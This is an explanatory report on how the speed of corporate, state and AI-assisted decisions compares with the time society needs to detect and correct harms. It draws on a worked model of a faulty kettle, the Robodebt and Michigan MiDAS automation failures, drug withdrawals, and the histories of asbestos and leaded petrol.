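# Institutional decision speed and the time society has to correct harms

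## What a correction window is and how its length affects harm

Companies and governments usually need months or years to make a large decision and carry it out. A manufacturer designs, tests and ships a product before anyone can buy it, and a ministry drafts a rule and takes it through a legislature before it takes effect. The courts, regulators, journalists and researchers who find and repair the resulting harm also work slowly. Some writers on artificial intelligence think the slowness of large organisations has given outsiders time to notice and respond, which has protected people from some of the harm those organisations could do. They may be wrong, and slowness may have been mostly a drawback, but if they are right, an organisation that used AI to decide and act within hours would remove a safeguard that nobody designed.

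Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, made the claim in a December 2018 video. He was answering people who say that corporations already are misaligned superintelligences, meaning agents that outperform any individual and pursue goals other than humanity's. Some add that society has kept corporations under tolerable control and could perhaps do the same with AI. Miles replied using two measures from computer networking. *Throughput* is how much work a system completes in a given time. *Latency* is how long it takes to complete one task or respond to one event. A disk sent by post has high throughput because it carries a vast amount of data, but it also has high latency because the data may take days to arrive. A dial-up connection has low throughput and low latency.

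In Miles's account, corporations resemble the disk. They can finish tasks too large for any individual by having thousands of people work on separate parts. But many tasks have steps that must follow one another, and a system cannot respond faster than its slowest component. A corporation's components are people, and in practice it responds far more slowly than one person would. Miles considers this a big part of why corporations are relatively controllable, since even governments can sometimes move fast enough to deal with them. Software with general intelligence might combine a corporation's throughput with response times that no human could match, and nobody has experience of that combination. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, makes the same distinction in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's terms, describing corporations as close to "collective superintelligence" but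 lacking "speed superintelligence", since no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute.

The comparison between corporations and AI is older than the video. The science-fiction writer Charlie Stross (2018) spoke of "the very old, very slow AIs we call corporations" in a December 2017 keynote, *Dude, you broke the future!*. Boing Boing (2017) noted that the writer Ted Chiang shared the view. Stross was mainly interested in the goals of corporations, which pursue revenue much as the AI in a well-known thought experiment pursues paperclips, whatever the harm to everyone else. He took little comfort from their slowness, because in his examples the law is slower still. The European Union began requiring websites to display cookie notices in 2011, when sites could already track visitors without cookies. Uber was eight years old and had spread around the world by the time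 the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service. The publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, credits Stross with the phrase "slow AIs" and adds the case of Purdue Pharma, which was penalized for its marketing of the opioid OxyContin only after most of the damage had occurred.

So people have used the same comparison to support both the view that governments can keep up with corporations and the view that they cannot. Miles words his own claim cautiously, saying "sometimes" without counting the occasions. To keep the comparison simple, he also leaves out companies that use AI, although these companies will decide whether the safeguard lasts.

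His disk example also shows that whether slowness protects anyone depends on which stage is slow. The disk arrives late, but everything on it arrives at once. A company can likewise deliberate for two years and then put a product into a million homes within a month. Its latency is high, but outsiders who first hear of the product when it injures someone have gained nothing from the two years of deliberation.

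### Four intervals in one product launch

Suppose a company makes an electric kettle whose handle can come loose and spill boiling water on the person pouring. A manager proposes the kettle in January. Design, testing, tooling and shipping take fourteen months, and the first customers use it in March of the following year. Those fourteen months are the *lead time*, the period from when a decision is proposed to when it first has an effect. If the company fixes the handle during this period, no customers are scalded.

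The company first sells the kettle in one region, then adds shops and countries, and takes three years to reach as many homes as it ever will. Those three years are the *spread time*, the time a decision takes to go from its first effect to its full scale.

*Correction time* also starts with the first effect, so it runs alongside the spread time, and it ends when a remedy works. People have to notice an unusual number of scalds, trace them to the handle and rule out careless pouring. The company or a regulator has to decide on a recall, and owners have to give up their kettles or get the handles fixed. Suppose all this takes two years. A recall notice that most owners never read would not end the correction time.

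Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, applies a similar test to public policy on robots. He divides the delay into the time before robots' deployment and effects become reliably visible, the time from a verified signal to a substantive response, and the time before support reaches the affected workers or regions. Liu counts the opening of a formal regulatory review as a substantive response, but not public statements or preliminary consultations. In this respect his measure is looser than correction time, because opening a review does not itself correct the harm.

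Detection can take a long time even when nobody conceals anything. In Liu's warehouse example, mobile robots take over the carrying while staff keep picking and packing. Employment statistics show that these workers still have jobs but generally don't capture the change in their tasks, pace and autonomy. A response that relied on such statistics would begin only when someone lost a job.

The *correction window* runs from the proposal of a decision until its harm can no longer be prevented or undone. The lead time is the first part of this window. In the kettle example, the window closes at a different time for each person. Nobody can undo a bad scald, but a recall in the third year still protects people the handle would have injured in the fourth. For other decisions, the window closes for everyone at once. Correction time is a separate quantity, which has to fit into the part of the window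 left after the first effect.

An off switch does little to shorten correction time when detection is the slow step. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener described the owner of an automated bottle factory who programs it for maximum output. The stock of unsaleable bottles bankrupts him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have stopped the line at any time in those six months, but he didn't know that he needed to. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles may be sound but the patient cannot stand, because muscles and tendons no longer convey the body's position.

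### A model of harm before correction

The following model is an illustration made for this report, and its numbers are invented. Injuries per month rise at a constant rate from zero at the first sale to a maximum, R, at the end of the spread time, S. They stay at R until correction at time C, when they stop. Total harm is the area under a graph of injuries per month against time.

If correction comes while the kettle is still spreading, so that C is at most S, the area is a triangle with base C and height R×C/S. Total harm is then

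R × C² / (2S).

If correction comes after the kettle has reached its full scale, the area is a triangle of R×S/2 for the spread and a rectangle of R×(C − S) for the months that follow. Together they make

R × (C − S/2).

If R is 100 injuries a month and C is 24 months, the three-year rollout makes S 36 months and the total 100 × 576 / 72, or 800 injuries. If the company reaches every home within one month, with the same kettle, defect and regulators, the second formula applies and the total is 100 × 23.5, or 2,350 injuries.

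| Spread time, in months | Injuries before correction at 24 months |
|---|---|
| 72 | 400 |
| 36 | 800 |
| 24 | 1,200 |
| 12 | 1,800 |
| 1 | 2,350 |

A faster rollout increases harm only up to a limit of R×C injuries, here 2,400, which is what an instantaneous launch would cause. Shortening the rollout from three years to one year adds 1,000 injuries, from one year to one month adds 550, and from one month to an instant adds 50. Once spread is much faster than correction, nearly all the remaining harm depends on how long correction takes, so shortening a one-month rollout to one day would hardly change the danger of a single launch.

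Faster correction reduces harm at any speed of spread. With the three-year rollout, halving the correction time to 12 months cuts injuries from 800 to 200, because the hazard lasts half as long and fewer homes have the kettle when it ends. With the one-month rollout, it cuts them from 2,350 to 1,150. That prevents twice as many injuries, but the total is still higher than the 800 from the slow rollout with the slower correction. Keeping the one-month rollout to 800 injuries would require getting from the first scald to a working remedy in eight and a half months.

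If spread time doubles from 36 to 72 months and correction time doubles from 24 to 48, total injuries also double, from 800 to 1,600. Injuries remain a third of the ceiling R×C because the ratio of C to S is unchanged, but the ceiling has doubled. If both intervals were halved instead, the total would fall to 400. In this model, slow spread by companies therefore helps only if it is slow relative to correction by regulators, and slowing both equally increases harm. The fear about AI is that it will speed up action more than correction, whereas speeding up both equally would reduce the harm from any one launch.

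This matters because the two speeds often have a common cause. The committees that hold up a launch may also hold up a recall. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that layers of procedure, overlapping responsibilities and fear of liability make organisations intervene more slowly and less coherently in AI-intensive systems, so that extra governance slows an urgent response when people most need it. The paper does not measure this effect, but the kettle example illustrates the harm it could cause. Suppose a new layer of approval adds six months to the lead time and six months to any recall. With the three-year rollout, correction now takes 30 months and injuries rise from 800 to 1,250. The additional review would have to catch the loose handle before launch at least 36 per cent of the time to bring the expected number of injuries back to 800, assuming that the old review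 would always have missed it.

Lead time appears in neither formula. If nobody uses the fourteen months before launch to look for the fault, the kettle injures as many people as it would have with a lead time of fourteen days. Lead time can reduce harm in two ways. Someone may examine the proposal and change it, which would have prevented all 800 injuries. Or people outside the company may prepare, for instance by having hospitals record the make of kettle in every scalding case, which would shorten the correction time. Outsiders can do either only if they know about the proposal, and a company usually has commercial reasons to keep its plans secret.

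Even inside the company, time alone is not enough. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a person overseeing an AI system needs good evidence, enough time to weigh it, the authority to step in, and a practical way to change what happens. A tester who has fourteen months but cannot stop the launch has enough time but lacks the necessary authority. When a slow organisation has caught its own mistakes, the reason may be the delay, or it may be that somebody with authority was looking for them.

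### Harm that becomes final on a fixed date

The kettle keeps injuring people over time, so a late remedy still helps those it has not yet injured. For some other harms, a remedy can come too late to help. Stross remarked of the Uber ruling that a taxi driver can get very hungry in eight years. A driver who sold her car and left the trade in the third year gets nothing from a judgment in the eighth year.

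Let D be the number of months between the first effect of a decision and the date on which its harm becomes final. Correction prevents the harm if it comes before that date and has no value afterward. If D is 12 months, shortening the correction time C from 13 months to 11 prevents the harm, but shortening it from 24 to 13 does not. For harm with a fixed deadline, only relative speed matters, so doubling both C and D leaves the outcome unchanged, whereas slowing everything down doubled the injuries from the kettle.

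Average decision times can be misleading. A regulator that takes four months to decide half of its cases and sixteen months to decide the other half has an average of ten months, but it misses a twelve-month deadline half the time.

When the first effect is final, as with the demolition of a building, D is zero and the correction window is only the lead time. Wiener was describing this situation when he wrote about machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people lack the data to intervene before the action is complete. He advised anyone starting such a machine to be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. For such decisions, a long lead time helps more than any improvement in courts or regulators, provided someone uses it.

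Most large technologies become gradually harder to reverse. Liu cites two older ideas about this. The *pacing problem* is the growing gap between fast technical change and slower legal and institutional adaptation. The *Collingridge dilemma* is that people can shape a technology most easily before they fully know its consequences, and find it harder to control once those consequences are visible and the technology is deeply embedded. This limits the value of a long lead time. Changes are easy to make before launch, but the evidence that would justify them may not exist until customers start using the product.

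### What the model leaves out

The model includes injuries but leaves out the kettle's benefits. In the 24 months before correction, the one-month rollout causes about three times as many injuries as the three-year rollout, but it also gives people about three times as many months of use. If the kettle does more good than harm even with a bad handle, the slow rollout makes customers worse off overall than the fast one. Little benefit is lost by delaying a kettle, but delaying a medicine can lead to deaths it would have prevented.

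The model also covers a single decision, while companies make many. A firm that launches a new kettle every month may have replaced a model several times before anyone traces an injury to it, and investigators who must examine thirty models will probably take longer over each. Repetition can also help, since a manufacturer who learns about the loose handle can correct it in every later design. Sienicki and Sienicki address this problem in AI by comparing the typical interval between consequential changes to deployed systems with the time needed to assess those changes and respond adequately. They caution that a shorter interval between changes does not by itself show that safeguards are inadequate. Existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or the developer may postpone deployment until further controls are ready. Similarly, a safety standard for handles lowers R whatever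 the values of S and C, so it protects the buyers of the next ten models without anyone having to react to each.

The model's third omission is that people notice a large harm sooner than a small one. It holds correction time at 24 months in every case, which may make fast spread look worse than it is. Suppose investigators begin work after 200 injuries and then need 12 months to find the cause and remove the kettles. With the three-year rollout, the 200th injury comes after 12 months and correction at 24 months, so the total is 800, as before. With the one-month rollout, the 200th injury comes after two and a half months and correction at fourteen and a half, so the total is 1,400 instead of 2,350. The faster rollout still causes 600 more injuries than the slower one, but earlier detection prevents 950.

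How much earlier detection reduces the harm depends on which step is slowest. People detect rapid harm sooner, but investigation and recall still take 12 months, and 1,200 of the 1,400 injuries occur during that time. Earlier detection also requires that people can count the harm and connect it with a cause. A hospital can count scalds, but the changes in Liu's warehouse could spread to every warehouse in a country within a year without any alarming change in the employment figures. Earlier detection would then do nothing to offset the faster spread.

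## What committees, approvals and human labour do to the speed of decisions

Organisations leave records of their lead time, which is a mixture of study, waiting and work. Auditors, officials and campaign groups have timed two American procedures, the making of federal regulations and the environmental review of federal projects, closely enough to show part of that mixture. Australia and the state of Michigan removed steps done by people from their benefit systems, and courts, auditors and journalists have documented the results.

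### From proposal to effect

Suppose a US federal agency wants factories to fit guards to a dangerous machine. Its staff draft a rule, its economists estimate the costs and benefits, and its lawyers check that Congress has given the agency the power to issue it. Senior officials sign the draft. If the rule is economically significant, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews it too. The agency then publishes the proposal, collects public comments and revises the text. A rule with a large economic impact must wait another 60 days before it takes effect, which gives Congress time to consider it. Even after the rule takes effect, the agency still has to find money for inspectors and instruct them, and factories have to buy and fit the guards.

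Agencies sometimes shorten this sequence. They can skip the published proposal if they find good cause, according to a 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. In another 2026 report, GAO found that the health department sometimes started the 60-day period when it put a rule on display, before official publication, which left Congress less time to consider the rule.

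Estimates of how long a rulemaking takes depend on the starting point. In 2009 GAO looked at 16 rules and found an average of about four years, with a range of about one year to nearly fourteen. The consumer group Public Citizen counted from a rule's first listing in the government's agenda of planned regulations. It found that an economically significant rule takes about two and a half years, and almost four at the Environmental Protection Agency, as Legal Planet reported in *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* counts from the first published notice and gives a median of 401 days, with 46 per cent of rules finished in under a year.

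The three samples differ, so subtracting one figure from another does not give an exact answer. The gap still suggests that much of a rule's lead time passes before the agency publishes a proposal. During that time, outsiders may know a rule is coming but have no text to object to.

Early consultation is associated with longer rulemaking. In Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, economically significant rules took 4.4 years on average when the agency asked for views before drafting, twice as long as rules without that step. Legal Planet cautions that the consultation may not cause the delay, since agencies may use it mainly for rules that are already complicated or contentious.

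The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their projects. The most thorough form of study is the environmental impact statement. An agency announces the statement, publishes a draft, issues a final version and then signs its decision. The Council on Environmental Quality (2025), a White House office, analysed 1,903 of these statements in *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)*. For statements finished in 2024, the median time from announcement to final version was 2.2 years, down from 3.6 years in 2019. A few took far longer, including fifteen that took between thirteen and fourteen years. Agencies complete about 99 per cent of environmental reviews by shorter procedures.

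| What the clock covers | Duration |
|---|---|
| Whole rulemaking, 16 rules (GAO) | about 4 years on average |
| First agenda listing to final rule, economically significant rules (Public Citizen) | about 2.5 years on average |
| First published notice to final rule (Cato Institute) | median 401 days |
| Announcement to final impact statement, 2024 (Council on Environmental Quality) | median 2.2 years |
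| Final impact statement to signed decision, 2010–2024 (Council on Environmental Quality) | median 2.8 months |

The time an institution takes to make a decision depends more on the steps its procedure requires than on the decision's importance. Congress has a fast procedure for repealing recent regulations, and the Center for Progressive Reform found that 15 repeals under it took an average of 48 days. Agencies had spent years writing many of the repealed rules.

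### Examination, queues and labour

Nobody knows how much of the 2.2 years agencies spend studying the environment. They have not consistently recorded when work on a statement paused, so the Council on Environmental Quality's figure includes the pauses. The waiting is easier to see in the last step, after the analysis is complete. Regulations require an agency to wait at least 30 days between the final statement and its decision, but the median wait is 2.8 months. The typical project therefore waits nearly two months longer than required, which the Council attributes to factors other than its regulations.

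The time a decision takes is most likely to protect people when it is spent examining the proposal, because specific people can then read it and object. A lawyer can advise that the plan is illegal. A resident can comment on a draft and, if the agency ignores a serious point, raise it in court. The R Street Institute (2021) found that agencies which spend longer on environmental documents tend to win more of their court cases. The Forest Service, which works quickly, was 1.4 times as likely as other agencies to face a lawsuit. The slower agencies may win more because they dealt with more of the objections, or only because the extra time made their documents harder to attack. The Forest Service may be sued more often because more people oppose its decisions, rather than because it works quickly.

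Time in a queue usually delays a decision without improving it. A file that waits four months for a signature is no better examined at the end, and the delay harms someone, who may be a patient if the file concerns a new medicine. Opponents can use the wait to find a lawyer, talk to a journalist or lobby a legislator, but only if the proposal is already public.

Human labour slows decisions because an organisation that needs five hundred clerks to carry out a policy has to recruit and instruct them, and they can process only so many cases a year. That limit holds even if every clerk obeys. The clerks also see individual cases, so they can question an instruction, refuse it or leak it. Many won't, perhaps because they agree with the policy, fear for their jobs, or handle only one step and never see the harm. Automation removes the limit on volume and the potential objectors at the same time,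 which makes it hard to tell afterwards which loss mattered more.

People can easily overrate any one of these delays. The Center for Progressive Reform argues that environmental review is rarely the main reason a project takes a long time to get from proposal to implementation. Where that is right, abolishing the review would remove the chance to object without making the project much faster.

### Robodebt

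Australia's Department of Human Services paid benefits that depended on a recipient's income each fortnight. For some years it had compared the income people reported with what employers told the tax office. A mismatch does not prove an overpayment, so the department chose about 20,000 files a year where overpayment seemed most likely and gave each to a compliance officer. The officer read the file, asked the recipient for an explanation and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay information. The department could claim a debt only after these steps. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, describes this process in its overview, which the law blog barnoldlaw (2023) reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*.

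The replacement, later known as Robodebt, left out the officer's inquiries. Software took the pay an employer had reported for a period, often a whole year, and divided it evenly among the fortnights. Someone might earn $26,000 between July and December, then lose the job and truthfully report no income while on benefits from January to June. Averaging the pay over the year's 26 fortnights gives $1,000 each, so the software would calculate $1,000 of unreported income for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits.

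The department wrote to tell recipients to explain the mismatch online. If they did not reply, or if they confirmed the annual figure without knowing how the department would use it, the system raised a debt, and the department could add a 10 per cent penalty. Recipients had to disprove earnings from up to five years before, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters. Only about 40 per cent of people had made contact during the pilots, so the department had reason to expect that most recipients would end up with averaged debts.

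In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 notices a week, roughly the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. Comparing those rates gives a fifty-fold increase, which somewhat overstates the change because a notice only opened a case that a review would have finished. The savings depended on volume. The department had identified 866,857 possible overpayments for the first three financial years it wanted to examine, and reviewing them at the old rate would have taken its officers 43 years.

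According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The court's later judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

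The approval had been quick. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which based entitlement on actual fortnightly income. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the proposal went to the minister on 12 February 2015, he authorised further work on 20 February, and a cabinet budget committee approved the scheme on 25 March, 41 days after the proposal reached him. The February document stated that the scheme would need new legislation, but the version that went to cabinet stated that it would not, and did not mention averaging. The Commission found that one official had intentionally misled Social Services staff while the cabinet version was being prepared.

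Correction took much longer than approval.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | The scheme starts with pilots that staff carry out by hand |
| September 2016 | The department releases the online system in full |
| December 2016 | The press reports wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community services, writes to the minister |
| January 2017 | The department pauses the online system to make improvements |
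| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reports that the system follows the law, and the department resumes |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors advise in a draft that averaging is not permissible |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reaches the same view |
| November 2019 | The government stops raising debts on averaged income alone, people with debts start a class action, and the Federal Court declares in a case the government has settled that such income cannot establish a debt |
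| May 2020 | The government announces refunds and cancels unpaid debts |
| June 2021 | The Federal Court approves a settlement of about $112 million |
| August 2022 | A new government sets up the Royal Commission, which reports in July 2023 |
| June 2026 | The Federal Court approves a further $475 million in compensation |

The government took 52 months from the first Robodebt pilots to stop the practice, and another six to promise to repay the money. The scheme was meant to save money, but its total cost to the government was more than $2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026).

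Detection took very little of this time. Within about three months of the full release, newspapers were reporting demonstrably wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service had told the minister that averaging was producing them. Most of the next three years went on denial and on advice that nobody acted on. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Ministers then cited the Ombudsman's favourable report against their critics, so an examination that should have exposed the scheme protected it. An administrative tribunal repeatedly set aside averaged debts, but the department corrected only those cases and carried on. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so few other people could use them. The solicitors' opinion of August 2018 stayed in draft.

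### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, on new unemployment claims in October 2013. The software looked for signs of fraud and in many cases issued the fraud finding itself. A state lawyer disclosed at a hearing that it also reviewed claims from the previous six years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*. State law prescribed penalties of 400 per cent for people found to have committed fraud.

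The 93 per cent error rate that news reports usually give for MiDAS comes from a partial review of 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone. Michigan Public reported that review in *State review* (2016). The state finished checking the rest in August 2017, and the final figures are somewhat lower. In *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency said it had examined 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed.

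| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85 per cent |
| Computer, then a human investigator | 22,589 | 44 per cent |

About 34,000 computer-only findings were therefore wrong, as were about 10,000 in which an investigator took part. Most of these people had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. The software could find a discrepancy in wage records, but a finding of fraud also required a judgment about intent.

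The agency issued computer-only fraud findings for 22 months, until August 2015, when people who had lost benefits or paid penalties still had no general remedy. It settled a lawsuit over the findings in early 2017 and began refunding $20.8 million that August, almost four years after the system started. Poor notice caused some of the delay. *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) reports a state auditor's finding that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they missed the deadline to appeal. Only 8 per cent of the fraud findings that were appealed were upheld. The appeals showed that something was badly wrong, but not how common the errors were, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

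### How much of the harm came from speed

Averaging was unlawful regardless of how quickly it was done. If Robodebt had sent its 20,000 notices a week but claimed no money until an officer obtained real pay records, many people would have received a worrying letter and searched for old payslips, but they would not have been given an unlawful debt. Removing the computer would not have been enough to prevent the harm. In the 2015 pilots, staff handled the cases by hand but still used the employer's figures to raise a debt when a recipient failed to respond, following a new rule that no longer required them to check.

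At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, the department would have processed about 87,000 files between July 2015 and November 2019. Even if every file had produced an unlawful debt, it would have pursued about a fifth as many people as the 433,000 it actually did. Limited staff would have prevented most of the harm without anyone noticing that the rule was wrong.

A similar estimate is possible for the ignored warnings. By 27 January 2017, when the complaints were already public, the online system had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people. If the government had abandoned averaging then, perhaps three-quarters of the people it eventually pursued would have been spared. The true share is probably a little lower, because the January count leaves out debts from the pilots and the manual version of the scheme. Either a slower scheme or an earlier end would have spared many of the same people,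 so the estimates for speed and for ignored warnings can't be added together or used to assign each cause a percentage of the harm.

What officials knew has been harder to establish than the numbers. In 2021 the judge who approved the first settlement saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then brought out new evidence. In 2026 another judge of the Federal Court of Australia wrote that if the lack of a legal basis was not clear in March 2015, it certainly was by 2017. People close to the work had also given warnings. The Mandarin, in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, describes an employee who emailed the head of the department in 2017 about the change in how staff calculated debts, and a tax official who asked the department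 to stop using the tax office's data until it explained what it was doing with them. So some people still objected after automation, but their refusal would no longer have delayed any notices.

Haste explains some of the technical faults but not the averaging. The department released the online system before properly evaluating the pilots, and had scheduled user tests of its screens for the following year. The lawyers had found the problem with averaging before the proposal reached the minister, but the document given to cabinet did not mention averaging, so a cabinet committee would not have learned of the problem even if it had taken a year. A vote on legislation, however, would have required Parliament to debate a retrospective change to the basis on which people had received benefits, and the Royal Commission was certain that this would have met parliamentary and public opposition. Bypassing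 that step saved the department time, but it also meant avoiding the people most likely to object.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme gave weight to both explanations. It called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm, in a passage that the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* quotes. Yet few of the Commission's 57 recommendations would slow decisions for the sake of delay. It wanted budget proposals to include any legal advice on whether they need legislation, managers to respond to feedback from frontline staff, and independent experts to be able to inspect the rules inside automated systems. It also wanted departments to finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not, which would make correction faster.

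In Michigan, the agency reversed 85 per cent of the findings the computer made alone and 44 per cent of those an investigator had handled. The investigators may have caught many mistakes, but cases were not assigned at random, and the software may have referred the ones with better evidence. The error rate with investigators was still terrible, so having a human in the procedure did not guarantee a sound finding. Bad data may account for some of the errors. *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, published by Government Technology, describes records obtained by the Detroit Free Press. They point to a fault in importing information, which meant that the system often accused people without having all the facts it needed.

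Speed may have helped to expose Robodebt. The department had used averaging in limited circumstances for years, often with the recipient's agreement, and the 2015 pilots caused no national scandal. The scandal came within about three months of the department starting to send 20,000 notices a week. A slower scheme with the same rule would have harmed fewer people each year, but it might have lasted much longer before enough recipients compared their letters.

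## How long it has taken to correct corporate and state harms

The Australian government took 52 months to stop using income averaging in Robodebt, but one scheme can't show whether that is unusually slow. Medicines allow a comparison because companies and regulators have withdrawn hundreds of them for similar reasons and on known dates. Asbestos, leaded petrol, ozone-destroying gases and an American study of untreated syphilis add only four cases, but their histories explain more about why correction took as long as it did.

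### Medicines withdrawn from sale

For *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016), Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson searched World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites, reference books and medical journals for medicines that a company or regulator had taken off the market. They found 644 and excluded 182, mostly herbal or over-the-counter products and medicines withdrawn for commercial reasons. For each of the other 462, they looked up the years of its launch, the first published report of the harmful reaction, and its first withdrawal in any country.

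| Interval | Median, all 462 medicines | Median, launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report of the reaction | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

The years before the first report are mostly spent detecting the harm, and the years after it are spent tracing the cause and deciding what to do. Times varied widely around the six-year median. About a quarter of the medicines left the market in at least one country within a year of the first report, and another quarter took fifteen years or more.

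Harms from medicines are now detected sooner, but earlier reports did not lead to faster withdrawals. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that detection may be faster partly because more people now take each new medicine. If so, the medicines resemble the kettles, whose rapid sales led to earlier detection but not to a shorter investigation.

The figures for newer medicines are biased towards short delays because the search ended in 2014. A medicine launched in 2005 could enter the study only if it was withdrawn within nine years, whereas one launched in 1961 had half a century. This cut-off must account for some of the fall in the median from six years to three. There is also a sign of real improvement, since over 80 per cent of withdrawals from 1985 onwards came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half in the whole sample. The cut-off does not explain that difference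 if medicines were grouped by year of withdrawal, as the wording suggests.

Medicines linked to deaths have often stayed on sale for years. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015), in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, examined 95 medicines for which death was a documented reason for withdrawal. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38 per cent were withdrawn in at least one country within a year of the first reported death, 15 per cent in the second year, and 47 per cent later. The average delay was 13 years when the deaths came from overdoses and 4 years when they occurred at normal doses. This difference is reasonable, since a medicine that kills only in overdose may still be worth prescribing. The longest delay was 56 years, between the first reported death from the sedative phenobarbital and its withdrawal in Sweden in 1985.

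These delays understate the failure because withdrawal in one country leaves patients elsewhere exposed. Of the 462 medicines, only 43 were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. The delays also overstate the failure, because a first report may be no more than one doctor's suspicion, and a sensible regulator would not withdraw a useful medicine every time that happened. Even at the time of withdrawal, the best evidence in 71 per cent of cases was a set of case reports. Regulators may also have reduced the harm earlier by adding warnings to labels.

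Neither study reports how many patients took each medicine, so neither can show whether slow-selling medicines did less damage before withdrawal. Answering that question requires longer histories that cover both a product's growth and the dates of the warnings.

### Asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects such histories, and the agency published a second volume in 2013. The agency asked specialists to date the early warnings about each hazard and describe how people responded.

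| | Asbestos in Britain | Leaded petrol in the United States | CFCs worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Mining begins in Canada in 1879 | 1923 | 1930s |
| First credible warning | 1898 | 1922 | 1974 |
| First effective action | Factory dust rules in 1931, rarely enforced; controls on users in the 1980s | Limits set in 1973 and upheld in court in 1976 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Full remedy | Ban in 1999, but people exposed earlier are still dying | Phase-down ends about 1995, but lead remains in the soil | Ozone layer still recovering |

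Slowness can both limit and prolong the harm from a single product. These effects can be separated by changing one interval in the product's history while holding the others fixed. If the product would have caused much more harm by reaching full scale immediately, with correction coming when it did, then its slow spread protected people. If acting on the first credible warning would have prevented most of the harm, with the product spreading at its actual pace, then slow correction allowed that harm to continue.

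Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* begins its account of the British warnings in 1898, when Lucy Deane, one of the country's first women factory inspectors, reported injuries to asbestos workers' lungs and described the jagged dust as it looked under a microscope. Her superiors circulated the report widely, but nobody followed it up. In 1906 a French inspector reported about fifty deaths among women who worked in asbestos textile production. A British inquiry that year left asbestos disease off its list of industrial diseases, after a doctor testified that employers were now taking considerable care to control dust.

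The first health survey of asbestos workers, in 1930, found that two-thirds of those employed for twenty years or more had asbestosis, a lung disease caused by the dust. The rules that followed in 1931 covered only part of the manufacturing process, and inspectors brought two prosecutions under them in the next 37 years.

Asbestos use grew throughout this period. European imports did not peak until the mid-1970s, almost a century after mining began. If use had risen in a straight line from 1879 to 1975, only 4 per cent of the total by 1975 would have come before Deane's report and 29 per cent before the 1931 rules. The true shares were probably lower, because new materials tend to catch on slowly. On the same assumption, an industry that reached its 1975 size immediately in 1879 would have used twice as much asbestos by 1975. Slow growth therefore greatly reduced people's exposure. It also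 gave the authorities decades in which they could have prevented nearly all the harm, but they left most of that time unused. By one estimate, made for Greenpeace Netherlands, a Dutch ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims.

Asbestos use grew over a century, but mesothelioma, the worst of the diseases it causes, is also slow to develop. This cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen appears on average about forty years after exposure, and a few months of exposure can be enough to cause it. By 1960, when researchers in South Africa published the evidence linking it to asbestos, about 70 per cent of the use up to 1975 would already have taken place, assuming straight-line growth. Controls strict enough to prevent asbestosis would also have prevented many of the cancers, even though nobody in 1898 had yet connected cancer with the dust.

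Gradual improvement also made the danger harder to prove. Dust levels in factories fell over the decades, so each new study of sick workers described conditions that employers could say they had already changed. It took another twenty or forty years to show whether the new conditions were safe, and by then employers had changed them again. According to Gee and Greenberg, the belief that lower exposures must be safe was one of the main reasons control measures failed.

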